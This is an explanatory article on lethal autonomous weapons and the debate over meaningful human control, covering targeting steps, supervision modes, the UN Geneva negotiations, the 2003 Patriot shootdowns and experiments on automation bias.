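# Autonomous weapons and the principle of human control in international cooperation on military AI

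## Autonomous weapons and the ways a human can control them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats usually call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS. Armed forces have used them for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles. Most governments say that humans must keep control over them, but agree far less on what that control consists of. An attack has several stages, and a person can have a lot of influence at one stage and none at the next.

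The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, describes how autonomous weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The weapon's sensors measure heat, shape, speed, sound or radio signals. It compares the readings with a generalised "target profile" and strikes if they match. The person who activated it therefore doesn't know exactly what it will hit, when or where. An autonomous weapon doesn't need artificial intelligence, so a landmine set off by a footstep qualifies. A missile that steers itself does not qualify if a person chose its target. The Pentagon's definition is close to the ICRC's, and delegates in Geneva agreed on their own in 2026.

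### One attack, step by step

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides an attack into six steps, which American airmen call the "kill chain": find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), on the ICRC's blog, the researcher Merel Ekelhof used the same steps to follow a routine mission in which an F-16 pilot drops satellite-guided bombs on a military compound at night, through cloud and heavy rain.

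1. Find. Sensors detect a possible target. People act here by deciding in advance where to look and for what. Planners already have the compound's coordinates, so the pilot only has to fly towards them.
2. Fix. Someone identifies the object and pins down its position. This is the point at which a person can ask whether it really is what it appears to be. The F-16 pilot can't see through the cloud and relies on the identification that others made before take-off.
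3. Track. Sensors stay on the target so that nobody loses it or confuses it with something else. A compound doesn't move, so there is little to do.
4. Target. This step holds both the selection and the decision. Staff check the law, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and obtain approval. It can be the longest step of the six. For the compound, intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have finished it before the flight.
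5. Engage. The bomb's computer suggests the best moment for release, the pilot presses a switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates.
6. Assess. People try to establish what the weapon hit and whether to strike again. The pilot saw little, so others may have to gather the evidence later.

This pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses whether the attack is lawful. The pilot releases the weapon but exercises less judgment than almost anyone else involved. Ekelhof concludes that control in a modern air force is spread over many people at many moments, and that the question of whether the operator controls the weapon may be about the wrong person.

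That conclusion best fits planned attacks, which staff normally prepare over three or four days. When a target turns up unexpectedly, they run the same six steps in minutes, and the U.S. Air Force warns that this shorter cycle is riskier because it leaves less time for detailed coordination. An armed drone that spots a target can complete the first two steps almost at once and may then strike without a lengthy approval process. The crew's judgement then matters much more, because fewer people have already checked the target.

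### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human control of weapons come from the campaign group Human Rights Watch, which in 2012 sorted weapons by the human operator's role. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reproduced the scheme in *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017). A weapon with a human in the loop can select targets and use force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop acts by itself, supervised by an operator who can override it. A weapon with a human out of the loop selects and attacks targets without human input.

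A remotely piloted drone is the standard example of a weapon with a human in the loop. Its sensors and software may help to find a target, but it does not attack until an operator authorises it. However, the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* points out that a weapon that has to wait for a person loses much of the speed that made autonomy attractive.

The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980, is an example of the second arrangement. Ships in the Red Sea have used it against Houthi missiles. A sailor normally controls the gun directly, but if more missiles arrive than a person can follow, the operator switches it to an automatic mode, as Horowitz explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). In that mode, its computer works out whether an object on the radar is getting closer, whether its path leads to the ship and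 how fast it is travelling. The gun fires only at objects that are heading for the ship within a set speed range. An operator watches and can abort.

This supervision is more limited than it sounds, however. According to SIPRI, crews of such defences use the autonomous mode only when an engagement would be too fast for a human to respond. The operator's ability to veto any single burst of fire is therefore weakest in the situation the mode is meant for. The operator does control when the mode is turned on and off.

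The usual example of a weapon with a human out of the loop is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that attacks air-defence radar. A loitering munition is a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. The crew chooses the area and launches the Harpy, which flies there along a programmed route, turns on a seeker that picks up radar signals, ranks what it finds by rules that people wrote beforehand, and attacks. A later version can stay in the air for nine hours, long enough for a good deal to change around a radar station.

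Some soldiers dislike the third label. A writer on The Cove, an Australian Army website, proposes "human starts the loop" instead, because people set the limits of a Harpy attack and launch the weapon. The objection is fair, since the crew does make real decisions, although it makes all of them before the target appears.

The labels also describe how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself. The Harop, a successor to the Harpy, can find and attack targets by itself or with an operator who watches through its camera and can call off the dive until a few seconds before impact. When Azerbaijan used it in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2016, its forces reportedly kept the operator in the loop. Inspecting the munition beforehand would not have revealed which mode they would choose.

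### Software that only advises

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions to people but does not release weapons itself. The ICRC excludes such software from its definition of autonomous weapons, and in theory the distinction is clear. A prominent current example of a decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir makes for the US armed forces. Brian Hudson, in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), describes it as a platform that analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. The Pentagon made it an official long-term programme in March 2026.

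Of the six steps, Maven helps with finding and identifying targets and can feed into selecting them. An autonomous weapon does those same jobs, but with Maven a human approves the attack after a target is selected. How much the two differ therefore depends on how much control that approval gives the human.

In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. This averages about one target every minute and a half. The figure does not show how long anyone spent on a given target, because many teams work in parallel and planners may have prepared much of the list well before the war. Still, former officials told O'Connor that the people behind these systems may be unable to keep up with them. Critics raised a similar worry at a Washington hearing in September,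 as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

Besides enough time, the approver needs something to check the machine's answer against. In its 2017 survey, SIPRI counted 154 military systems with some autonomy in targeting, 50 of which used target-recognition software only to aid a human who decided whether to attack. Forces used such software mainly when the target was out of the operator's sight or moving too fast for a person to identify. In those cases, the operator often has little besides the software's output on which to base an approval.

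Suppose an officer approves each target on a machine-generated list after a few seconds, with no other source of information. Removing the officer would change very few of the strikes. Yet the system still counts as decision support, so a treaty on autonomous weapons that followed the ICRC's definition would not cover it. Such quick approval is a concern when nobody has examined the target beforehand. An F-16 pilot also takes only a moment to press the switch, but does so after other people have spent days on the target.

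### What the person is supposed to judge

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, determines what a person must assess before approving an attack. Three of its rules govern nearly every attack, and the ICRC states them roughly as follows.

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. They may not attack civilians, unless and for as long as those civilians take a direct part in the fighting, and they may not attack soldiers who are surrendering, wounded or otherwise defenceless.
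- Proportionality: nobody may launch an attack if the civilian harm to be expected from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.
- Precautions in attack: those who plan and carry out an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and keep civilian harm to a minimum. They must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.

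Each of these depends on facts that can change quickly. A civilian lorry that an army borrows to move troops is a lawful target only while the army is using it, and a wounded soldier can gain protection within seconds. A person using most weapons can check such facts shortly before the strike, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to judge them earlier. In the ICRC's view, the attack begins at activation, and the user must be satisfied at that moment that every strike that might follow, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active, would be lawful. States disagree about how many limits on autonomous weapons these rules already imply.

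### How the subject came to Geneva

Governments have argued about this mainly within one treaty, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose full title refers to weapons "deemed to be excessively injurious or to have indiscriminate effects". The Convention has 128 parties, works by consensus, and regulates particular weapons through separate protocols. One protocol restricts mines and booby-traps, another restricts incendiary weapons, and a third, from 1995, prohibits blinding lasers. The laser protocol matters to supporters of new rules because states agreed on it before armies had widely used the weapon. The mines protocol is a less encouraging precedent. States tightened it in 1996, but most of them found the result inadequate for anti-personnel mines and banned those mines in a separate treaty in 1997.

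Several bodies, including the parties to the Convention, took up autonomous weapons in 2013. In April Christof Heyns, then the United Nations rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, published a report on them. The Red Cross and Red Crescent societies passed a resolution calling on states to consider the weapons' humanitarian consequences, according to the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's *Towards a Movement position on autonomous weapons*. In November the Convention's parties met in Geneva and told their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts, which took place in 2014. After further meetings in 2015 and 2016, the parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts, in which delegates have negotiated since 2017. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces this sequence.

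### Empty approvals and real limits

Delegates to the November 2013 meeting received a memorandum from Article 36, a small British organisation named after the treaty article that obliges states to check new weapons for lawfulness. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) asked them what would count as "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The memorandum included the word "meaningful" because, it argued, a person could be in the loop and merely press a fire button every time a light came on, knowing nothing else. Article 36 (2016) later made this argument one of two premises. The first is that a machine applying force with no human control at all is broadly unacceptable. The second is that a human who presses "fire" on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not provide the necessary control.

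The same memorandum gives a contrasting example. Some artillery shells release sensors that search a patch of ground for the heat of a vehicle engine, and the weapon strikes the first object that matches. No one approves that strike, but the commander has decided where the patch lies and knows its size, and the weapon works alone for only a short time. Article 36 reasons that if the area is small and the time brief, the commander can know what else is there, weigh the danger to civilians and decide against firing. These limits provide the control that approval was supposed to provide. They provide it poorly if the target profile is loose, since a tractor or a school bus also has a warm engine.

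Having a human in the loop at the moment of the strike therefore does not guarantee meaningful control, and arguably is not necessary for it. People on different sides of the debate accept some version of this. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote American policy on these weapons, wants officials to stop talking about loops because the word suggests a continuous oversight that even ordinary weapons lack, as the F-16 mission shows. He prefers the term "human judgment", meaning an informed human decision before the use of force. The United States has also opposed the phrase "meaningful human control", arguing that many of today's precision weapons would not meet that standard.

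The disagreement is about how much a single advance decision can cover. Article 36 feared that, as sensors and software improved, armies would let weapons operate over wider areas for longer and still describe them as under human control. Horowitz imagines a future uncrewed aircraft that a commander sends into a war zone with orders to shoot down enemy bombers. It fires without further approval, and the commander is accountable for what it does. Horowitz considers this an exercise of human judgment. The 2013 memorandum's reasoning implies that nobody could conclude this without knowing how large the zone is, how long the aircraft will stay there, and what else in the sky its software might mistake for a bomber.

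## What meaningful human control requires

### Origin and components

Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" and was using it to criticise British policy by April 2013, seven months before its memorandum reached delegates in Geneva. Ministers had promised Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared this promise with a 2011 doctrine note from the Ministry of Defence. According to the note, letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and entirely legal if the software properly assessed what the law requires. The promise and the note did not quite contradict each other, because a person always sets at least some of a weapon's parameters. A promise of human control alone therefore ruled out very little, and Article 36 asked the government to specify how much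 control it meant.

The full demand was for meaningful human control "over individual attacks", but many people later dropped those three words. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warned that this left unclear what humans should control. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* says the phrase could mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions, or over individual attacks. The choice matters because, for example, the crew of a Phalanx in automatic mode controls the weapon system but may have little say over a particular attack.

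Article 36 wanted a person to judge each new attack before the weapon began it. This did not mean a human decision before every shot, because under the law of armed conflict one attack may include several strikes on several objects. Article 36 later explained that armies might otherwise stretch the word "attack" to cover a whole operation. An officer could then approve the operation on its expected overall results, even if some of the strikes within it would be unlawful on their own. The weakness of this position is that nobody has fixed where one attack ends. A commander might reasonably treat a group of enemy vehicles as a single target if they are on ground the commander knows well. As the vehicles spread out, the commander knows less about what is around them. Article 36 admitted that the law alone does not settle when one judgement stops being enough.

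In 2013 Article 36 named three requirements: information for the people planning the attack, a deliberate human act to start it, and accountability for the outcome. By 2016 it had added a fourth, the quality of the technology, and had widened the requirement for a deliberate act to include a chance to intervene later.

The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, meaning that it responds in expected ways, seldom fails, fails safely when it does, and works in a way its users can understand. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) complained that negotiators had deleted a rule requiring these qualities from their draft. By July 2026 the draft final report contained such a rule again, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

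Users also need accurate information about the goal of the attack, the weapon and the surroundings. They must know which objects match the target profile, including objects they don't want to hit, and whether the warhead has a wide or narrow blast. Article 36 adds that terrain matters as well as the size of the search area, because a commander may understand a large area of open sea better than a small area of land. Many people can gather this information, as they did for the F-16 mission, but it must eventually be combined so that someone can make an informed judgement.

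That judgement has to be timely, because people enter and leave the area and the commander's aims may change. Article 36 therefore thinks that a weapon that operates for a long time may need some means of stopping it. Human Rights Watch told a consultation in May 2025 that an off switch is useful only if there is enough time to use it.

The last component is accountability, which extends from the commander to the people who build and maintain the weapon and those who supply the information. It does not replace the other three. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful accountability is possible only where there is meaningful control. An army can always name an officer to take the blame, but that does not make the officer better able to foresee or prevent a mistake.

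### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to turn the idea into conditions that engineers could design for. They started from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for what they do if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces can fail the first condition, because they may see that a stranger in the street needs help and still be unable to go outside. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and they apply both conditions to it.

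The philosophers call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the "human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", meaning it must detect the facts that matter and respond to them as the responsible people would want. One can test this by asking whether the system would detect children at the target if they were there and report none if they were not. A good test record does not prove that it would. The philosophers describe image software that learned to tell wolves from huskies and classified new photographs correctly. It did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures in its training data, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

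The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. This person need not be in control at the moment of the strike. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to steer when the crash happens but is still responsible for it because of the earlier decision to drink.

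The Harpy, an Israeli munition that hunts radars, shows how a weapon can partly meet these conditions. Its commander wants to destroy radars that help the enemy shoot down aircraft. The Harpy tracks that reason fairly well because it attacks only radars that are transmitting. But the commander also has reasons to hold back, for example if a family has parked next to the radar. The Harpy's seeker detects only radar signals, so it would dive anyway. It also cannot respond to a change of plan if its crew cannot recall it. If a ceasefire began hours into its flight, it could still attack a radar that its commander no longer wanted to destroy. The operator of a Harop, who watches through a camera and can abort the dive, could take account of both the family and the ceasefire.

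Whether the Harpy meets the tracing condition depends on the people who use it. An officer who orders the launch meets the condition if they know that the seeker can't detect people, have checked what surrounds the likely radar sites, and expect to answer for the result, even if the strike comes hours later. An officer who thinks the weapon avoids civilians does not. The manufacturer's engineers know that it doesn't avoid them, but they don't meet the condition either if they consider the weapon's use to be the army's business. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this kind of failure, in which the programmers know the system's limits and the commanders accept responsibility, but no one person does both.

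Critics of autonomous weapons such as the philosopher Peter Asaro think that a person must always decide shortly before each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, because a person can control something from a distance in space and time. But they also disagree with the legal scholar Mark Roorda, who argues that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's existing targeting procedures. A procedure can require a general to assess a weapon's accuracy, its resistance to hacking, the training of its operators and much else, but it can't guarantee that the general understands these things.

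A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both conditions, as the philosophers acknowledge, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander knows it. Meaningful control in this sense makes it clear who is responsible for an attack but does not make the attack lawful. The definition also does not specify whose reasons a system must respond to or how reliably it must do so, and engineers cannot design for tracking until somebody has decided both.

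### Three families of control measures

Armies also need practical measures that produce such control. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) sort these measures into limits on the weapon, limits on its surroundings, and human supervision. The report came out of a joint SIPRI and ICRC project. At a workshop held as part of the project, experts tried out combinations of measures on fictional land, sea and air weapons.

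Limits on the weapon restrict what it may attack, where, for how long and with how much force. A designer can narrow the target profile to tanks or make the weapon shut down when it leaves its area. Users can add schools and hospitals to a list of places that the weapon must not strike. These limits keep working even if the enemy jams the radio link. However, a target profile describes only physical features, which may stay the same when a person or object gains legal protection.

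Limits on the surroundings keep civilians away from the weapon. Navies declare exclusion zones at sea, and armies put up fences and warning signs around anti-vehicle mines. Such limits can also help a weapon meet the tracking condition without being changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a self-driving car that copes badly with cyclists. It could remain under meaningful control if it drove in separate lanes, where it would never meet them. Similarly, a Harpy is easier to control over an empty desert than over a city. But armies often fight in towns, where they can rarely keep everyone out.

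Human supervision lets a person watch the weapon and step in. Boulanin and colleagues distinguish four arrangements. People may choose every target themselves, pick from a list the system provides, approve a target the system has selected, or merely hold a veto while the system attacks. Boulanin and colleagues write that the list and approval arrangements may in effect be autonomous weapons "masquerading as remote-controlled systems" if people only rubber-stamp the system's choices.

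Good supervision can also take a lot of people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a rule by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that operating robots safely takes one person per vehicle, one per payload, and one safety officer. One armed drone with a single payload would need three people, and a swarm of twenty would need 41. An army that buys a swarm to save personnel is unlikely to accept that ratio, so it would have to rely more on other kinds of control.

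Boulanin and colleagues expect armies to need all three kinds of measure in most foreseeable situations. The right mix depends on the weapon, its users and the place. Where people react too slowly, as in missile defence, the limits on the weapon and its surroundings must be stricter. Weapons that attack people would probably always need human supervision, because a soldier can surrender at any moment. Some weapons that attack only objects might not need it in narrow circumstances. Careful design cannot replace control at the point of use, because the user has to judge the specific attack.

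### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how such measures can substitute for one another. Suppose a munition that carries many small warheads searches an area for military vehicles. The area also contains 100 civilian vehicles, and the munition has a 0.5% chance of mistaking each one for a target and striking it. The chance that it spares all 100 is 0.995^100, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one wrongful strike is about 39%.

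The commander could reduce the number of civilian vehicles to 20 by drawing a smaller search area or closing roads. Alternatively, a human reviewer could check each target before the strike. A careful reviewer who catches four errors in five lowers the risk to each vehicle from 0.5% to 0.1%, while a rushed one who catches one in five lowers it only to 0.4%.

| Arrangement | Civilian vehicles | Risk to each vehicle | Chance of at least one wrongful strike |
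|---|---|---|---|
| No limits, no reviewer | 100 | 0.5% | 39% |
| Fewer vehicles, no reviewer | 20 | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Careful reviewer | 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Rushed reviewer | 100 | 0.4% | 33% |
| Fewer vehicles and a rushed reviewer | 20 | 0.4% | 7.7% |

With these numbers, cutting the area to a fifth reduces the risk as much as a careful reviewer does, even though no human approves the strikes. Requiring a rushed reviewer to approve each strike barely reduces it. A rule that only required human approval would therefore allow the rushed reviewer, with a 33% risk, and prohibit the smaller area without a reviewer, with a 9.5% risk. The benefit of a smaller area does not depend on anyone's concentration, but it does depend on the commander knowing roughly how many vehicles are there. Evidence is needed to establish how often real reviewers catch a machine's errors.

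The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so that mistaking one vehicle does not make the munition more likely to mistake another. That is unlikely in practice, because software that takes one delivery van for a missile launcher will probably do the same with an identical van. With the same average error rate, wrongful strikes would then come in clusters. More missions would pass without any, but a mission that went wrong would hit more vehicles by mistake. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to catch every error. A reviewer who sees only the image that misled the software may well miss the hardest cases.

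### Three competing phrases

Governments and campaigners use different phrases for the control they want. Stop Killer Robots prefers "meaningful human control", and the ICRC used it again in the title of a statement on 18 November 2026. The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not require a person to approve each strike. The Geneva drafts of 2025 used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Britain's defence AI strategy had already rejected weapons that attack without "context-appropriate human involvement", according to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*.

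*Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025), written for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, describes a May 2025 discussion of the difference between judgement and control. Britain defined judgement as the ability to decide what to do, such as where and when to use a weapon, and control as the means of intervening and limiting the weapon's effects. Under these definitions, a commander can exercise judgement by launching a weapon that nobody can influence afterwards.

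The three phrases lead to different results for Horowitz's imagined aircraft, which a commander sends into a war zone to shoot down enemy bombers. The American phrase permits the mission if the commander made an informed decision at the start. For Article 36, control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need fresh consideration, so the mission would probably fail that test. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the negotiators' draft of December 2025, falls between the two. It calls on states to limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, but it does not call for a new human judgement before each attack. It would let the aircraft attack several bombers over a marked stretch of sea for an hour, which Article 36 might reject, but would not allow an open-ended patrol, which the American phrase does not rule out.

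In one respect, the December 2025 draft is stricter than Article 36's version. Under the draft, every autonomous weapon should have a means of timely deactivation or a mechanism that destroys or disables it. A heat-sensing artillery shell with neither would fall short of the draft, but the shells that Article 36 described in its 2013 memorandum could meet its version even if nobody could stop them after firing. By contrast, it is hard to think of a weapon that would fail the American standard and meet the other two, since both also require human judgement.

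All three phrases seem to exclude the operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on, but a rule might not cover that operator's weapon. The July 2024 draft, reproduced in Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), also covered weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation". The December 2025 draft no longer had that sentence. It described an autonomous weapon as one that works without human intervention, so a state could argue that pressing the button is an intervention and that the weapon falls outside the definition. The 2024 draft also banned weapons that operate without appropriate control or human judgement. By December 2025 only a duty to ensure control remained. Human Rights Watch wanted an explicit ban and considered such substance more important than the choice of phrase.

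There is also disagreement over the word "context-appropriate". Most delegations that discussed it at the May 2025 consultation thought that the control needed depends on the situation. Ireland suggested that a weapon on the open sea might need less direct control than one in a city. iPRAW, an international panel of researchers on the regulation of these weapons, illustrates the point with two weapons that select and attack targets without human help. One shoots down incoming shells, and the other also fires back at the place they came from. Sound design and continued supervision could be enough for the first, but before the second fires back, someone must understand the situation at the source and make a legal judgement.

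Human Rights Watch would reverse the order and let the available level of control determine where an army may use a weapon. It doubted that autonomous weapons would be used only in unpopulated areas, because existing weapons tend to spread and be misused. The two approaches differ in hard cases, such as when an army wants to use a weapon in a city but cannot supervise it well. A state could call limited control "appropriate" for the circumstances, whereas Human Rights Watch would conclude that the army should not use the weapon there.

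### Is the phrase too vague?

Critics of "meaningful human control" often say that it is too vague to guide anyone. Australia's delegate took this view in a session of the Group of Experts, according to the machine-generated transcript in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2025). Russia and the United States made a similar complaint about "context-appropriate human judgement and control" at the May 2025 consultation. Russia called the term subjective, while the United States argued that states interpret such terms differently and that combining judgement and control in one standard leaves even more room for interpretation. The United States wanted negotiators to spell out the existing legal rules and specific measures for following them.

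Russia's objection that "meaningful human control" is vague is fair, but it applies equally to the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Article 36 pointed out in 2016 that replacing "meaningful" with "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" still leaves open what human control is required. The objection also fits badly with Russia's own position that each state should choose its methods of control, since a vague standard leaves states free to do so.

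Supporters reply that some vagueness helps states to agree. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for a committee of scholars who favour robot arms control, say the phrase has a "constructive ambiguity" that makes dialogue easier, though they also think somebody must define it. Later events partly support the claim that vagueness helps. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft in September 2025, when delegates were still debating what its phrase on control meant. On 4 September 2026, the Group of Experts adopted its final report by consensus, according to its chair (UN, 2026). The report refers to "control and human judgement", the word order that the United States and South Korea had favoured in 2025.

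However, states that agreed on the wording still disagreed about what it meant. In another UN transcript from 2026, Turkey states its understanding that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Few states ask for constant direct control, but many want the phrase to add something to existing law. The ambiguity helped produce a text that everyone could accept, but it also let at least one state accept the text on the understanding that it changed nothing.

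At the May 2025 consultation, Article 36 gave a stronger answer to the charge of vagueness by calling the phrases a shorthand that gets its substance from specific rules about the weapon and its surroundings. This is close to the American request for specific measures, and it suggests that much of the argument over adjectives matters less than it seems. Keeping the measures but dropping the general standard would still be risky. The December 2025 draft called on states to confine a weapon to "a defined perimeter" but set no maximum size. A state could draw the perimeter around an entire province and claim to have complied. Other states could object only by appealing to a more general standard, arguing that no commander could know what was inside.

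Even a vague standard can rank some arrangements. Other things being equal, a munition that searches among 20 civilian vehicles is under more control than one that searches among 100, whichever of the three phrases is used. But none of the phrases defines whether a 9.5% chance of a wrongful strike is low enough.

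## How human control holds up in use

The safety a human reviewer adds depends on how often that person catches the machine's mistakes. Armies publish little about this, so much of what outsiders know comes from inquiries into accidents. Two of the best-documented accidents happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the Patriot, an American air-defence system with human operators, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

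### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot battery tracks objects in the sky by radar and fires missiles to intercept them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley describes both modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017), drawing on more than 35 years of work on such systems, much of it as a psychologist for the US Army.

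In the early hours of 23 March 2003, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait while a Patriot crew watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The crew's radar screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, says the crew complied with their rules for self-defence. The Cove gives a longer time, three minutes, but counts from the system's classification of the aircraft to its destruction.

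The inquiry found eight contributory factors, most of which were in place before the crew saw the symbol. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado matched them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of air traffic. They also lacked the codes for one of the identification signals that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's other identification signal, which was encrypted, had failed, probably because of a power fault that triggered no warning in the cockpit.

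Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the system would have reclassified it when the aircraft's flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". A human decided to fire, which would have satisfied a rule requiring human approval, but the crew had no source of information that could have contradicted the screen.

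Commanders responded by adding a human step. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. According to Hawley, the officer either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The first available launcher fired at once. The interceptor had no ballistic missile to hit, but its seeker found the F/A-18.

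An Army board recommended reprimanding that officer because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Why trust was a reasonable mistake

The figures help to explain why crews trusted the system. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days of war and only nine ballistic missile attacks on areas that Patriot defended. American Patriot units fired on only eleven occasions, and Hawley (2007) points out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that two of those engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. Measured against all 41,000 sorties, however, two wrongful shootdowns is about one in 20,000, which makes the system sound very reliable.

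Both figures describe the same system. When real targets are rare, even a tiny error rate per aircraft can make a large share of the alarms false. An operator who has heard only the error rate will see little reason to question an alarm, even though the share of false alarms is good reason to check.

Hawley traces the problem back decades. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there is far less to confuse with a target. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army did not fully fix this or teach crews about it. After the 1991 Gulf War, it reduced crews' training and experience. In a 1992 paper, Hawley had warned about relying on the automatic mode. The Army's board later judged Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

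The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote that, as of 2017, training was not much longer than before, and similar mistakes still happened in tests when events did not follow the script. The general who asked for Hawley's investigation described the job of watching the system as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Better training may not be enough, because people are poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right.

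Such accidents still happen. In December 2024, a US Navy ship mistook a friendly jet over the Red Sea for a Houthi missile and shot it down, according to New Lines Magazine. Both aviators ejected safely.

### Experiments on automation bias

Accident inquiries examine only cases in which control failed, because nobody convenes a board when an operator correctly overrules a machine. Experiments can count both failures and correct overrides. They can measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject it when it is right.

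*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment in a military setting. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer, received advice in most rounds that was described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had been thoroughly tested.

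Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Their willingness to follow the AI depended on their knowledge and experience of the technology. People with the least had a 20% chance of switching, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI seems to make people more deferential to it than none at all.

However, these figures measure influence more than bias, because they count switches towards right and wrong advice alike. The average participant also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two options, and taking advice can be sensible for someone that unsure.

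In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) studied people closer to those who will use such systems. In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets were already better at the task when practising, scoring 77% against the civilians' 52%.

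In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and civilians in 9.0%, counting trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets switched to it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Military training may explain the gap, but the experiment cannot prove it, since cadets differ from civilians in many ways.

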